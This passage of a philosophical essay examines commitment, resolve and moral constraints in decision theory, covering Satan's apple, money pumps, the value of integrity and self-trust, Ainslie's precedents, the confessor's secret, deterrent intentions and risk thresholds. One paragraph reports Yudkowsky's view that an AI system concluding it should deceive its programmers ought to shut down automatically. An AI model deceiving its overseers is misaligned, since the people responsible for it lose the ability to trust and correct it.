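Meacham compares the principle to an older defence of causal decision theory, which lets the man toss a coin to choose his city. If Death cannot predict the toss, the man has a 50 per cent chance of survival and no reason to keep changing his mind. But adding the coin changes the problem, because it gives the man more options and Death less foresight. Such a coin would be useful, but so would omniscience, and nobody thinks that excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who are not omniscient. Similarly, the fact that Eve would have been all right in a different situation does not justify the advice she gets in this one.

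He does accept a weaker principle, that if no theory could avoid a bad result without binding, the result is not a fault in any particular theory. This doesn't help causal decision theory, because some theories do not lead Eve to ruin even if she cannot bind herself.

His example is cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start. She considers strategies that specify an act for every situation she might face, and gives each strategy S the value

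CoEU(S) = c(w₁, S)u(w₁) + c(w₂, S)u(w₂) + …

Here c(w, S) is her initial probability that w would come about if she followed S, and u(w) is her initial utility for w. She then performs the act that the best strategy specifies for her present situation, even if she never made a plan or a commitment. The theory closely resembles updateless decision theory, and in both it is difficult to say which state of knowledge counts as initial. Meacham prefers to use the probabilities that she ought to have if she had no evidence.

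Since Eve has no best strategy, Meacham allows her any that comes close enough to the upper limit. Cohesive decision theory therefore permits her to stop but does not require it. He contrasts this with the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman, under which she must stop if she has planned to. But at each piece, some permitted strategy includes taking it and stopping later, so she could take every piece without doing anything the theory forbids. To prevent this, the theory would have to require her to keep to one strategy, and she would then need a reason not to exchange it for a slightly better one.

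Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory has other drawbacks. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the company at her local bar but expects that she will drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she will probably drink. He claims only that theories of this kind become more attractive once the Binding Principle is rejected, and accepts that standard decision theory may still be the best overall.

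He is right that the Binding Principle excuses too much. But the advisers suggest a better defence of causal decision theory, which is that each of Eve's choices is the best response to all her others, so there is no piece she should have refused, given what she did about the rest. This defence doesn't depend on what would happen if she could bind herself, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks following a decision theory should keep her in the Garden.

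### Discontinuity at infinity

Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek trace the problem to what they call a discontinuity at infinity. Rubio (2017) describes its structure in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, which uses their work to ask how God could choose among ever better worlds. The agent has a series of strategies, each better than the last, that approaches a limiting strategy, but the limiting strategy is worth less than the limit of the values of the others. In Eve's case, taking 0, 1, 2 or 3 pieces is worth 0, 1/2, 3/4 or 7/8. These values approach 1, but taking every piece is worth −9.

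Even a weaker rule than always taking the better option can ruin her. Rubio reports one from Bartha and his colleagues, under which she may not refuse a piece if some strategy that includes it is better than every strategy that leaves it out. If she refuses piece 10, she ends up with less than 1023/1024, whatever else she takes. If she takes exactly the first ten pieces, she gets 1023/1024. So she may not refuse piece 10. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so the rule ruins her by requiring her to take them all.

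If Satan set no deadline, Eve could keep taking pieces at a steady pace forever without ever having taken infinitely many. This solution is not always available. In another of their cases, St Peter lets a new arrival choose how many days to spend in Heaven by making one mark for each day in an infinitely long notebook. She has to make the marks in Hell, so if she never stops, she never gets to Heaven.

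Eve might instead treat her own choices as evidence about what she will do next. Suppose she initially gives a probability of 1/1000 to taking every piece, and thinks that otherwise she will stop after the first piece with probability 1/2, after the second with probability 1/4, and so on. By the time she has taken ten, the probability that she will take them all has risen to about 34 per cent. The next piece is worth less than a thousandth of a unit, so an evidential decision theorist would refuse it if refusing would show that she is not going to take them all. But once Eve realises that she reasons like this, she can be sure that she will stop, so the next piece looks safe again and her beliefs about herself no longer protect her.

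If neither binding nor self-knowledge helps, Eve is also open to a money pump. Suppose she begins with a plan to take no pieces, and a trader lets her add one piece after another for half of what each is worth to her. The fees are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. She ends up with a plan to take every piece, and gladly pays 1 more to go back to taking none. She then has her original plan but is 1.5 units poorer. Unlike the job candidate's preferences, hers contain no cycle, and nothing seems wrong with them.

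So an infinite money pump doesn't show that the agent's preferences are irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues say the same of infinite Dutch books such as McGee's, which assume that a package of bets must be good if each bet in it is good. Eve's apple is a counterexample to that assumption for infinite packages. The example doesn't discredit finite money pumps, and Gustafsson, who argues against infinite ones in *Money-Pump Arguments*, can still use the dean's three offers.

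### Binding and the cost ceiling

If the power to bind oneself is part of ideal rationality, an ideally rational agent never has to decide whether to keep a commitment, because she can remove that choice when she makes the commitment. The limit on acceptable losses is then the ex ante one, set when she commits, and nobody has to justify the loss when it occurs.

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that a person who lacks the power to bind herself is any less rational. Under causal decision theory, keeping a precommitment is worth at most zero to such a person when the time comes to keep it, however much she would have paid beforehand to be bound. Anyone who thinks she should keep her word needs a reason for each act of keeping it.

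Eve needs little reason to keep a plan to stop after ten pieces, because the rest of the apple is worth only 1/1024 to her. Breaking the plan once would not harm her, since she loses the Garden only by breaking it infinitely often. The woman whose one-in-a-million test has come, however, would lose 9 million in a single act by keeping her commitment. Cohesive decision theory would presumably require her to accept that loss, as long as the commitment was part of the best strategy at the start.

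Meacham argues that cohesive decision theory is justified to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. It seems right for Eve to leave a sliver of apple. Far fewer people would find it right to give up 9 million for a gain of 10 that is no longer available, so this justification is weaker when keeping the commitment means giving up more.

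## Integrity and honesty with oneself as goods with a price

An agent might give up 9 million to keep her word because keeping it matters that much to her. Let k be the value she places, for its own sake, on having kept a commitment rather than broken it. If breaking it would gain her L, apart from k, she keeps it when L is less than k and breaks it when L is greater. Either way she does what she prefers, so she is not resolute in the strict sense, and explaining her choice requires no special theory of commitment.

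Parfit's hitchhiker gets his lift if k, the dollar value he places on keeping his word, is above the 1,000 dollars the driver charges. Now suppose that k is 50,000 dollars, the rescue is worth 2 million to him, and the driver wants 1 million. Paying would leave him 1 million better off than staying in the desert. But once in town he would break his word, because he values keeping it at less than the million he would save. The driver foresees this and leaves without him.

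The value he places on his word, k, gives him a reason to pay, but it also limits how much he will pay and therefore which promises he can make. In this respect, k works like a fixed penalty for breaking a contract, except that no court has to enforce it.

Unlike Gauthier's baseline test, k does not depend on whether the commitment has benefited the agent. A man whose k is $50,000 would carry out a failed threat at a cost of $40,000, even though the threat gained him nothing. A k large enough to make him keep very large promises would also make him carry out ruinous threats.

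### Integrity, reputation and self-trust

An agent values integrity in itself if she minds breaking her word even when nobody finds out and nothing further comes of it. But k could also stand for her reputation with other people, or for her ability to rely on her own plans. One of these can be at stake without the others. Gauthier's farmer loses nothing in reputation by cheating her neighbour just before she retires to Florida, but she may still want to trust the resolutions she makes there. On the last day of her life she would have no use for self-trust either, and only integrity itself could give her a reason to keep her word.

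In *The Quaker and the Parselmouth*, Hoffman explains the value of reputation with an imaginary world of Quakers, who almost never lie, and Actors, whose words express only the mood of the moment. Anyone can lend to a Quaker, but nobody would lend to an Actor, so the Quakers do all the banking. A Quaker who cheated an Actor would destroy her own reputation, a valuable asset that the Actor never had, even though she might feel entitled to cheat someone who would have cheated her. Hoffman concludes that people should consider how honourable the other party is when deciding how far to trust him, but not when deciding how honourably to behave.

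He makes an exception for someone who signs a contract and then learns that the other party regularly breaks his word. She may withdraw, but she should try not to end up better off than if she had signed nothing. Otherwise, she and others will find it hard to tell her withdrawal from an ordinary breach.

A reputation is worth protecting only to the extent that a breach would damage it. If a breach has a 30 per cent chance of becoming known, which would cost the agent 1,000 in lost business, her reputation gives her a reason worth 300 to keep her word. Hoffman mentions a stricter rule from Paul Christiano. When Christiano considers an act, he pretends that choosing it would show everyone what kind of person he is. Under that rule, the agent would count the full 1,000.

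It is harder to put a value on self-trust. Gauthier writes that a person needs mastery over her future choices so that she can stand as her "own guarantor", a phrase he adapts from Nietzsche. A person who can guarantee her own later acts doesn't need a dentist or hypnotist to hold her to them. For Gauthier, this ability comes from reasoning correctly about commitments and is not an extra good to add to the outcomes, but one can still ask what she would lose without it.

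Suppose that being able to rely on her resolutions is worth 10 to her in every period from the next one on, and that each period counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before. If one breach would destroy this ability for good, the breach would cost her

10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.95² + 10 × 0.95³ + … = 10 × 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 190

She should then keep a resolution if breaking it would gain her less than 190. The figure depends heavily on how patient she is and on whether her self-trust would recover.

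| Discount factor | Self-trust lost for good | Self-trust lost for ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 59 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 76 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 95 |

A permanent loss of self-trust is only finitely bad for a human being, because nobody lives forever. If the future were endless, the loss would be infinitely bad without discounting, or at a discount factor of 0.95 if the value of self-trust grew by more than about 5.3 per cent a period forever.

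### Resolutions as precedents

One lapse can destroy a person's self-trust only if she takes it as evidence of what she will do in future. The psychiatrist Ainslie argues in *Recursive Self-Prediction* that people do treat their choices as test cases in this way, and that willpower comes from doing so. He starts from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. A simple version divides the reward's value by one plus the delay in days.

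Suppose that every evening a woman can either have a drink, which is worth 10 to her at the time, or feel well the next day, which is worth 15 to her then. Tonight, feeling well tomorrow is worth only 15/2 = 7.5 to her, so she drinks. Ten days earlier, she would have preferred to feel well, because the drink was then worth 10/11, or about 0.9, and feeling well was worth 15/12, or about 1.3.

If she thinks that tonight's choice will also determine the next seven evenings, she compares eight drinks with eight good days. The drinks are now worth 27.2 in total and the good days 27.4, so she abstains. If she thinks it will determine thirty evenings, the totals are about 40 and 45, and she could resist a drink tonight even if it were worth 15. How much she will give up tonight therefore depends on how many later choices she believes tonight's will determine.

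Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player would gain by cheating in any single round but both do better over many rounds by cooperating. The players here are the same woman on successive evenings. If she drinks once and stops believing that one evening predicts the next, she again compares 10 with 7.5, although neither the drink nor her liking for it has changed. Ainslie thinks that changes in what people predict about themselves can cause such swings in motivation.

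### Honesty with oneself

A person can rely on her own resolutions only if she is honest with herself about whether she will keep them. On Gauthier's view, a person cannot sincerely assure someone else that she will do something she expects not to do, though she may later change her mind for a good reason, such as a change in her values.

The hitchhiker whose word is worth 50,000 dollars to him therefore cannot sincerely promise to pay a million if he knows himself well. If he wrongly believed his word was worth 2 million to him, he could make the promise sincerely. A driver who could detect only lies would then take him to town, where he would realize his mistake and refuse to pay. He would have a rescue worth 2 million, less the 50,000 he lost by breaking his word, while a man who knew himself better would still be in the desert. So honesty with oneself can also leave a person worse off.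 But the mistaken hitchhiker would not fool a driver who could predict what people would do, not just whether they meant what they said.

Gauthier's condition seems too strict for people who doubt their willpower. A smoker who has tried to quit four times may think, on the evidence, that she will probably fail again, yet sincerely resolve to stop. She can say that the outcome is partly up to her, so she need not treat her prediction like a forecast about a stranger. But the hitchhiker can't say this. He expects to break his promise because he will think it not worth keeping, and he can already make that judgement in the desert.

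It is less clear whether someone who breaks a private resolution has been dishonest with anyone. Levy denies that forming an intention means making a promise to oneself that one must honour. Liberman notes that some philosophers think people have no moral obligations to themselves. Even if breaking a resolution wrongs no one, it can damage a person's trust in her own plans.

Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, connects intention with an aim to avoid "trust-regret", roughly the regret of having trusted oneself. A person could presumably feel such regret about a vow she has kept. If she ruins herself by keeping a foolish vow, she has good reason to wish she had not trusted the earlier self who made it. Keeping every resolution whatever the consequences is therefore a poor way to protect self-trust.

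### Escape clauses

An agent can avoid some of these drawbacks by deciding in advance when a commitment will not apply. The blogger Yvain, in *Applied Picoeconomics*, tried this after reading Ainslie, who recommends rules with as few loopholes as possible, because a drinker who makes an exception for his birthday will soon find another occasion to celebrate. But Yvain expected that he would some day have to break any rule, for example if a relative was in the emergency room. He also expected an oath to lose its power once he had broken it outright.

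He therefore swore to study for two hours a day, wrote down exactly what counted as studying, and listed the cases in which he could stop without guilt. He also allowed himself five days off a month without needing a reason, and limited the oath to one month so that he could revise it. He reports that he kept the oath exactly, after earlier resolutions had failed. In a thirty-day month, the days off would reduce his study time by at most ten hours out of sixty.

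This is one man's account of one month, and a reader replied that he had tried many such methods, each of which worked for a few days or months and then stopped. Still, the reasoning behind the clauses is sound. Inventing an exception under temptation breaks the rule, but using one written down beforehand doesn't. The exception also has to be hard to stretch. Anyone can count five days, but a person who allows herself to stop when she is "too tired" has to judge her tiredness just when she wants to stop.

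In the earlier example, suppose each period brings a 2 per cent chance of an emergency in which the agent would lose 500 by keeping the resolution. She would break it, since even losing self-trust worth 190 is a smaller loss. Her self-trust then has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each period, which lowers its value from 190 to about 135. If she adds a clause that releases her whenever she would lose more than 100 by keeping the resolution, her self-trust survives every emergency. The clause is worth about 55 to her, and it limits the loss from keeping the resolution to 100.

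Qualifying clauses are less useful when somebody else has to rely on the commitment. Hoffman observes that people who care a great deal about keeping their word qualify it before they give it, which can make them seem evasive to people who care less. Sometimes the other party will not accept the qualification. Gauthier's neighbour refuses a promise of help that covers only good luck. Similarly, a threat to retaliate unless retaliation would be disastrous does not deter anyone who expects it to be disastrous.

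### Staking everything on one vow

Yvain told himself that breaking his oath would doom him to a life of laziness, and remarked that Ainslie's theory seems to favour such exaggeration. Someone who backs a single vow with all her self-trust can withstand a temptation worth 190. If she spread it equally over ten vows, each could withstand only 19. But if she breaks the single vow, she has no self-trust left to back another.

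She is also likely to break such a vow if she is often tempted. According to the commentary *Willpower is overrated*, which replies to Ainslie, some studies find people resist temptation fairly well in daily life, while others find they succeed less than half the time. Even with a 99 per cent chance of resisting each temptation, she would have only about a 37 per cent chance of resisting a hundred in a row.

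The exaggeration also conflicts with honesty. If she has kept 99 resolutions and now breaks one, her record is still 99 per cent. If the value of self-trust is proportional to her reliability, the lapse has reduced it by about 1 per cent of 190, or 1.9. She could object that if a breach meant a loss of only 1.9, she would break her resolutions all the time and her record would soon be much worse. That is a good reason to take small lapses seriously, since a person who gives up studying to watch television tonight will probably do it again. But if she gives it up because her mother is in hospital, she learns almost nothing about what she will do on an ordinary evening.

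So self-trust is a good reason to resist small temptations but a weak one for accepting a ruinous loss. The more an agent would lose by keeping her word, the less she can infer from breaking it about how she will behave at other times. The woman who would lose 9 million by keeping her commitment could break it and still expect to keep to her diet.

### Does k solve the problem or change it?

Gauthier admits that people who place enough value on keeping their word will do better than his farmer, who places none on it. He considers the reply that this is not a problem, since people's characters often affect how well they do, but he rejects it. The farmer is able to help her neighbour, unlike someone too weak to lift a sack of grain, and on the orthodox view she lacks only a sufficient reason to do so. She asked how to pursue the aim she already has, and telling her that she would be fine if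 she valued her word gives her a new one instead.

This is a fair objection to anyone who uses k to defend strict resolve. An agent for whom k is zero gets no help from it, and she will not start to value her word just because she sees that doing so would be useful. But reputation and self-trust require no new aim, because they are ordinary consequences that she already has reason to count. Gauthier's problem then arises only when both are worth too little, as they are when the stakes are very high.

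DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics* offers a way to include values without treating them as one more preference. In his example, Joe is choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Joe is committed to his health, which means that he cares about it steadily, has feelings about it, and sees it as giving him reasons. A mere preference need not have these features. He adopts a plan of healthy eating and sticks to it. If he were a sophisticated chooser instead, he would have to drink a litre of water before going in to dull his craving for cake.

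On this account, Joe's value supports a whole pattern of choices, so he need not work out what each refusal of cake is worth. But DesRoches also reports an objection from Infante and colleagues that Joe may value spontaneity and small pleasures too. He must then decide whether this lunch is an occasion for resolve, which means weighing his health against other things again, and a prominent display of cake may influence his decision. Joe's case also gives no support to keeping a costly plan that would do him no good, because he values his health rather than having kept to a plan.

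### A k that grows with the stakes

If k is a fixed sum, we would expect people to be honest only when little is at stake. Hoffman thinks this fits the facts badly, since some people lie for very small gains and others keep their word when the stakes are very high. He quotes an essay by Yudkowsky about a man who left bagels in offices with a box for the money. About 89 per cent of people paid, but executives stole more than others, though they presumably needed the money less.

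Hoffman therefore considers an imaginary court that charges people 1.1 times the damage they do by breaking a promise. The hitchhiker would owe 1,100 dollars if he failed to pay 1,000, and 1.1 million if he failed to pay a million. He now keeps any promise of payment, so the driver who wants a million will take him. The cost he will accept is no longer capped at 50,000 dollars, and it can be arbitrarily large if promises can be.

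This removes the cap only where the harm to the other party grows as fast as what he would lose by keeping his word. If he has promised to fetch a friend from the airport, and she could take a taxi for 60 dollars, the court would charge him 66, so he would break the promise rather than miss an operation. Backing down from a failed threat usually harms nobody, so the court would charge nothing and he should back down. A k of this kind separates promises from threats much better than a fixed sum does.

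Hoffman sees two weaknesses in the proposal. People can easily persuade themselves that the imaginary court would excuse them, and the proposal still doesn't explain why anyone would steal a bagel. He suspects that some people hear words mainly as social moves. At school he asked friends to perform a Marx Brothers musical over the summer, and they agreed. He secured a venue and gave up looking for a summer job, but several of them took jobs and nobody learned their lines. He now thinks they had been expressing enthusiasm and never considered themselves committed. In such cases we can infer little about the size of k from a broken promise.

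### Williams on integrity

Bernard Williams would object to weighing integrity against other goods at all. In his part of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), an older colleague offers George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George strongly opposes this research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell him to accept, and would count his distress as one of the harms. Williams thinks this misunderstands George, whose opposition is one of the convictions he acts from rather than an unpleasant feeling. Asking him to set it aside whenever the utilitarian calculation goes against it would alienate him from his own actions.

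Williams later added that integrity is not itself a motive. People who have it act on what they care about most deeply. A hitchhiker with integrity might therefore pay because he owes the driver money. If he pays because keeping his word is worth 50,000 dollars to him, he is thinking about his own character when he should be thinking about the driver.

A decision theorist can answer that the man need not think about k. If he would pay at most 50,000 dollars, a k of 50,000 describes his choices, whatever his motive. This is true, but there may be no single maximum he would pay. He might pay 80,000 dollars to a poor driver but refuse to pay 20,000 to one who had gloated over his thirst. The values of k would then only describe his choices after he made them, and he could not use them to decide what to do.

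Williams refuses to assign integrity a value that can be traded against other goods, but this doesn't commit him to preserving it whatever the consequences. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but will release nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, and objects mainly to the utilitarian's view that the answer is obvious. He also held that some projects give a person their reason for going on living. Nobody could compensate that person for abandoning such a project, because they would no longer care about the compensation. Someone might give up everything else for such a project, but few people have many of them, and repaying a driver is hardly ever one.

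## Constraints on what may be done and on what may be promised

A person may treat keeping her word as a rule instead of a good to be weighed against others. Such a rule is a constraint, which removes options from consideration without changing their value. If she may never break her word, there is no limit on the loss she must accept to keep it. A rule against killing innocent people does limit what she may do to keep a commitment, because no commitment can then require her to kill them. But this rule limits what she may do to others, not what she may lose herself. It does not help the woman who faces a loss of 9 million, since keeping her word would kill nobody. Someone who has promised to kill an innocent person cannot follow both rules.

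### The confessor's secret

In *Prices or Bindings?* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a confessor who must keep secret whatever people tell him. A visitor says that tomorrow he will wipe out humanity with something he made in his laboratory. Yudkowsky asks whether the confessor should reveal the plan, and compares the case to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The visitor has already cooperated by speaking, because he expected the confessor to cooperate by staying silent. Yudkowsky does not find it obvious that the confessor should now betray him.

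The visitor would not have spoken to someone he expected to report him. Suppose that visitors judge correctly with probability a whether a confessor will keep their secret, and speak only if they think he will. A confessor who keeps secrets hears of the plan with probability a, and talks the visitor out of it with probability r. A confessor who would report the visitor hears of the plan only by mistake, with probability 1 − a, but then always stops it. Keeping secrets saves humanity more often if

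r > (1 − a)/a

If visitors are right 99 per cent of the time, the confessor needs to dissuade only about one in 99 of them. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, he needs to dissuade a quarter. These fractions do not depend on the number of lives at stake, which is the same under both policies. So there is no limit to the number of deaths the policy of silence can require him to allow, and if he follows it and fails to change the visitor's mind, he will let everyone die.

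When MinibearRex (2012) put the essay up for discussion again, the reader DanielLC replied that Yudkowsky would break his word to save the world, but that silence is the best way to save it if the visitor is rational enough to predict the confessor. On this reading, the promise does not matter in itself, and the confessor should report a visitor who would have confessed to anybody.

Readers of the same thread disagreed about whether stupid promises bind. One thought that an updateless agent would not make such a promise, or keep one made before adopting the theory. Another objected that an oath would be worth little if it lapsed as soon as the promiser decided it was stupid. Another reply was that someone who has made a stupid promise must now act either stupidly or dishonourably, and should not be surprised that a stupid act left her with only those options. This is reasonable if she alone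 will suffer, but keeping the promise might kill someone else, who has done nothing stupid.

Another objection concerns a sabotage mission in the Second World War, when Knut Haukelid and three others slipped aboard a Norwegian ferry to sink its cargo of heavy water, which Germany needed for its nuclear research. A watchman found them, believed that they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid thought of warning him but decided that it might endanger the mission. The sinking killed eighteen people. Yudkowsky writes that he cannot say a word against this, and a reader asks what Haukelid should have done if he had needed to promise not to harm the ship in order to get aboard. Under a strict rule of keeping his word, he would have had to let the cargo through, although without the promise he could have sunk the ferry with its passengers. The rule would therefore give his word to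 a watchman more weight than eighteen lives, which is hard to believe. A defender of the rule could say that he should have refused to promise, but then he would not have got aboard.

### Distrusting the conclusion that a terrible act is right

Yudkowsky discusses Haukelid in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), which defends rules against doing certain things even when they seem right. His example is that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found an exception. People's judgement tends to favour their own interests, so someone who concludes that he should rob banks for the greater good has probably gone wrong. Some kinds of act, such as self-deception, also occasionally end in disaster for reasons nobody foresaw.

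Suppose that killing an innocent person really is right in one in 10,000 of the situations in which someone considers it. She would recognise such a case 90 per cent of the time, but in 1 per cent of the other cases she would wrongly think that killing was right. When she concludes that she should kill, the chance that she is correct is

(0.0001 × 0.9)/(0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

or just under 1 per cent. This alone does not justify an absolute rule. If a mistake costs one life, she should still kill when being right would save more than about 111 lives on balance.

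Yudkowsky expects the objection that a person can redo the calculation and allow for her own errors, and he answers that the new calculation may be corrupt too. If an AI system concluded that it should deceive its programmers, he would want it to shut down automatically, without working out whether shutting down was worthwhile. People should likewise not wait until they are tempted before asking whether they know better than their rules. But he is unsure whether he can endorse rules that hold in every possible situation. Haukelid's case shows why, since the watchman was innocent and had helped him.

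Some readers were less convinced. One pointed out that people must first decide which rules deserve this protection, and that their upbringing might lead them to include a rule against questioning their leader. Tom McCabe wrote that he would have bombed Hitler's car in 1942 even with babies around it, and that self-interest could hardly explain this, since the SS might have tortured him to death. Another reader worried that careful people would follow such rules and lose to people who did not.

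The argument from error somewhat supports the confessor, because "I must break my word just this once" is a common excuse. But someone who concludes "I must kill these people because I gave my word" has also concluded that a terrible act is right, and should suspect a mistake even more strongly. So the argument supports a rule against killing more than it supports a rule against breaking promises.

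### Nozick's side constraints

Robert Nozick argued that people's rights limit how others may pursue their goals. Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate this with a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing another innocent person. If the sheriff's goal were to minimize innocent deaths, he should kill. In Nozick's view, that person's rights are instead a "side constraint" on whatever goals he has. The sheriff may save the others if he can do so without violating anyone's rights, but he is not required to save them. According to the notes, his duties therefore do not conflict.

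An oath can conflict with a side constraint. If the sheriff has sworn to protect the captives by any means, he has a duty to save them, and killing the man may be the only way. Someone who thinks the side constraint comes first will say that the oath never obliged the sheriff to kill. The oath then has an unstated exception, which he should mention if anyone is relying on him. If he may not kill to protect the captives, he may not honestly promise to protect them by any means.

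### Intending what it would be wrong to do

A threat also raises the question of whether someone who may not kill innocent people may *intend* to kill them if a certain thing happens. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) examines what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious. If a man sets out to murder someone, but his intended victim dies of a heart attack first, we think him as bad as a murderer. If he intends to kill his neighbour the next time the neighbour insults him, and the neighbour never does, we think him nearly as bad.

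Kavka objects that the principle judges an intention only by the act intended, while a deterrent intention also affects what other people do. Someone may form such an intention only to prevent an attack, with no desire to carry it out. Suppose that an attack would kill 50 million people and that retaliation would kill 50 million more. The attack is certain if the defender does not intend to retaliate, and has a 1 per cent chance if she does. The expected number of deaths is then 50 million without the intention and 0.01 × 100 million, or 1 million, with it. Kavka argues that in such cases it can be right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to act on it.

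In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan also denies that nuclear deterrence is immoral merely because it involves a wrongful conditional intention, though he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against it. An absolutist can resist by forbidding wrongful intentions as well as wrongful acts. Kavka admits that this avoids his paradoxes. He calls one such view Extreme Kantianism, on which only a person's character and will matter morally, and thinks it too one-sided to fit most people's beliefs. In the example, following it would add 49 million expected deaths.

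A good person may fail to deter an attack even if she agrees with Kavka, since on his view she cannot form the intention to retaliate if she is also rational. An enemy who knows this may attack her, although he would not have attacked a vengeful leader.

Kavka suggests that if she has no vengeful officer or automatic device to retaliate for her, she could try to make herself value revenge above innocent lives, perhaps through re-education. He concludes that a good person may be right to corrupt herself, and that a partly corrupt person may be wrong to reform.

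Thomas Nagel thought the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity was incoherent, because a person who acts justifiably keeps her integrity. Kavka answers that she may be justified in starting a process that later makes her a worse person. He imagines three people in this position. One refuses to corrupt herself, and we suspect she cares too much about her own purity. Another succeeds in corrupting herself, and we wonder how good she was to begin with. The third sincerely tries and fails, and we tend to admire her most, although her attempt may deter nobody. Kavka sees no entirely satisfactory way out.

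He also distinguishes deliberately risking a killing from risking a deliberate killing. Someone who drives too fast to get a patient to hospital does the first. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang does the second, and so does a leader who corrupts herself to make a threat. In either case, someone who accepts a constraint against killing has to know how much risk it allows.

### Infinite weight and lexical priority

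One way to include a constraint in decision theory is to make violating it infinitely bad. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing an innocent person then has an expected cost of

10⁻⁹ × ∞ = ∞

which outweighs any finite good. The agent may not take that chance to save a million lives. If every option carries some chance of a killing, every option is infinitely bad and the calculation cannot rank them.

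Lexical priority avoids this last problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a version in which each outcome has a pair of values. The first is −1 if the agent violates a constraint and 0 if she does not, and the second measures everything else. She compares the second values only if the first are equal. Suppose that one act saves a million lives with a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation, and that doing nothing carries no such chance. Their expected values are

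Act: (−0.000000001, 1,000,000)

Do nothing: (0, 0)

She must do nothing. If doing nothing carried a two-in-a-billion chance of a violation, she would have to act. Her options are now comparable, but she must minimise the chance of a violation no matter what else she has to sacrifice. The encyclopedia calls this requirement implausibly fanatical.

An absolute rule against breaking promises has the same problem. Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that whatever a person does, there is some chance that she is breaking a promise she has forgotten. If she may take no risk of breaking a promise, everything she could do is wrong. If she only has to minimize the risk, she should presumably spend her life searching old letters for promises she has forgotten.

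### Filtering the options

Someone can instead treat a constraint as a filter. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines the options that pass it as

A_C = {a in A : a satisfies C}

where A is the set of available options and C the set of rules. The agent then chooses only among the options in A_C. This saves effort, because she need not evaluate the others. But an option must satisfy the rules at every later time she considers, so fewer options pass as she looks further ahead, and sometimes none do.

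A woman who has sworn to kill someone, and who may neither kill nor break her word, has no permissible option. She could avoid this by never making a promise that might require her to kill, but almost any promise could require that in strange enough circumstances. Letting the rule against killing override the rule about promises is more practical. Her duty to keep her word then has a limit, though she may still have to keep it however much she suffers for it.

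The filter also leaves open whether an act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone satisfies the rule. If any chance of killing disqualifies an act, almost no act is permitted. If only the certainty of killing disqualifies it, the rule will hardly ever apply, as Huemer observes, since almost nothing is certain.

### Limits on risk

The obvious compromise is to forbid an act only if its chance of violating the constraint is above some limit t. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test this with two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You believe it is permissible to kill a skier who is doing this on purpose, but never one who is doing it innocently.

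Suppose that t is 10 per cent and each skier has an independent 6 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 per cent, so it seems that you may not shoot both. One could reply that you should judge each shot separately. On that view, you would be allowed to kill both skiers with two bullets, but not with a single bullet that would kill them both.

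The philosophers Aboodi, Borer and Enoch propose applying the limit to each possible victim instead of to the total risk. The risk to each skier is then below the limit, so you may shoot. Huemer answers with the example of a soldier who can end a war in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10 per cent chance of dying, so a limit of 10 per cent for each person would forbid the soldier to shoot the brother but allow him to destroy a city.

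Limiting the total risk is no easier to accept. Suppose t is 1 per cent and courts convict only defendants whose chance of being innocent is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 100,000. After a million convictions, they will have punished about ten innocent people, and almost certainly at least one. Under such a limit, no large society could have a criminal justice system unless it required near certainty in every case.

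These difficulties affect threats too. If each threat has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading the agent to kill innocent people, and her total risk must stay below 1 per cent, she may make ten threats but not an eleventh. Putting more threats into one policy raises the cost ceiling under Gauthier's baseline test, but it can make the whole policy impermissible if there is a limit on total risk.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) raises another problem for views on which only chances above the limit count. If every option exceeds the limit, the agent must choose the one with the smallest risk, regardless of the other consequences. With a limit of 10 per cent, she would have to prefer a 19.9 per cent risk of killing someone to a 20 per cent risk, even if the second option would save a million other people. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that the results of ignoring small chances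 also depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, a 20 per cent chance of killing someone this year consists of many smaller chances of killing someone in a particular minute, each of which may be below the limit.

### Finite weights

Huemer's own solution is to give each violation a finite weight W, so a chance p of a violation counts for p × W. If killing an innocent person is as bad as letting 1,000 people die, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is as bad as a millionth of a death, and the agent can drive to work. But she may also kill one person to save more than 1,000, so the constraint no longer rules out killing altogether.

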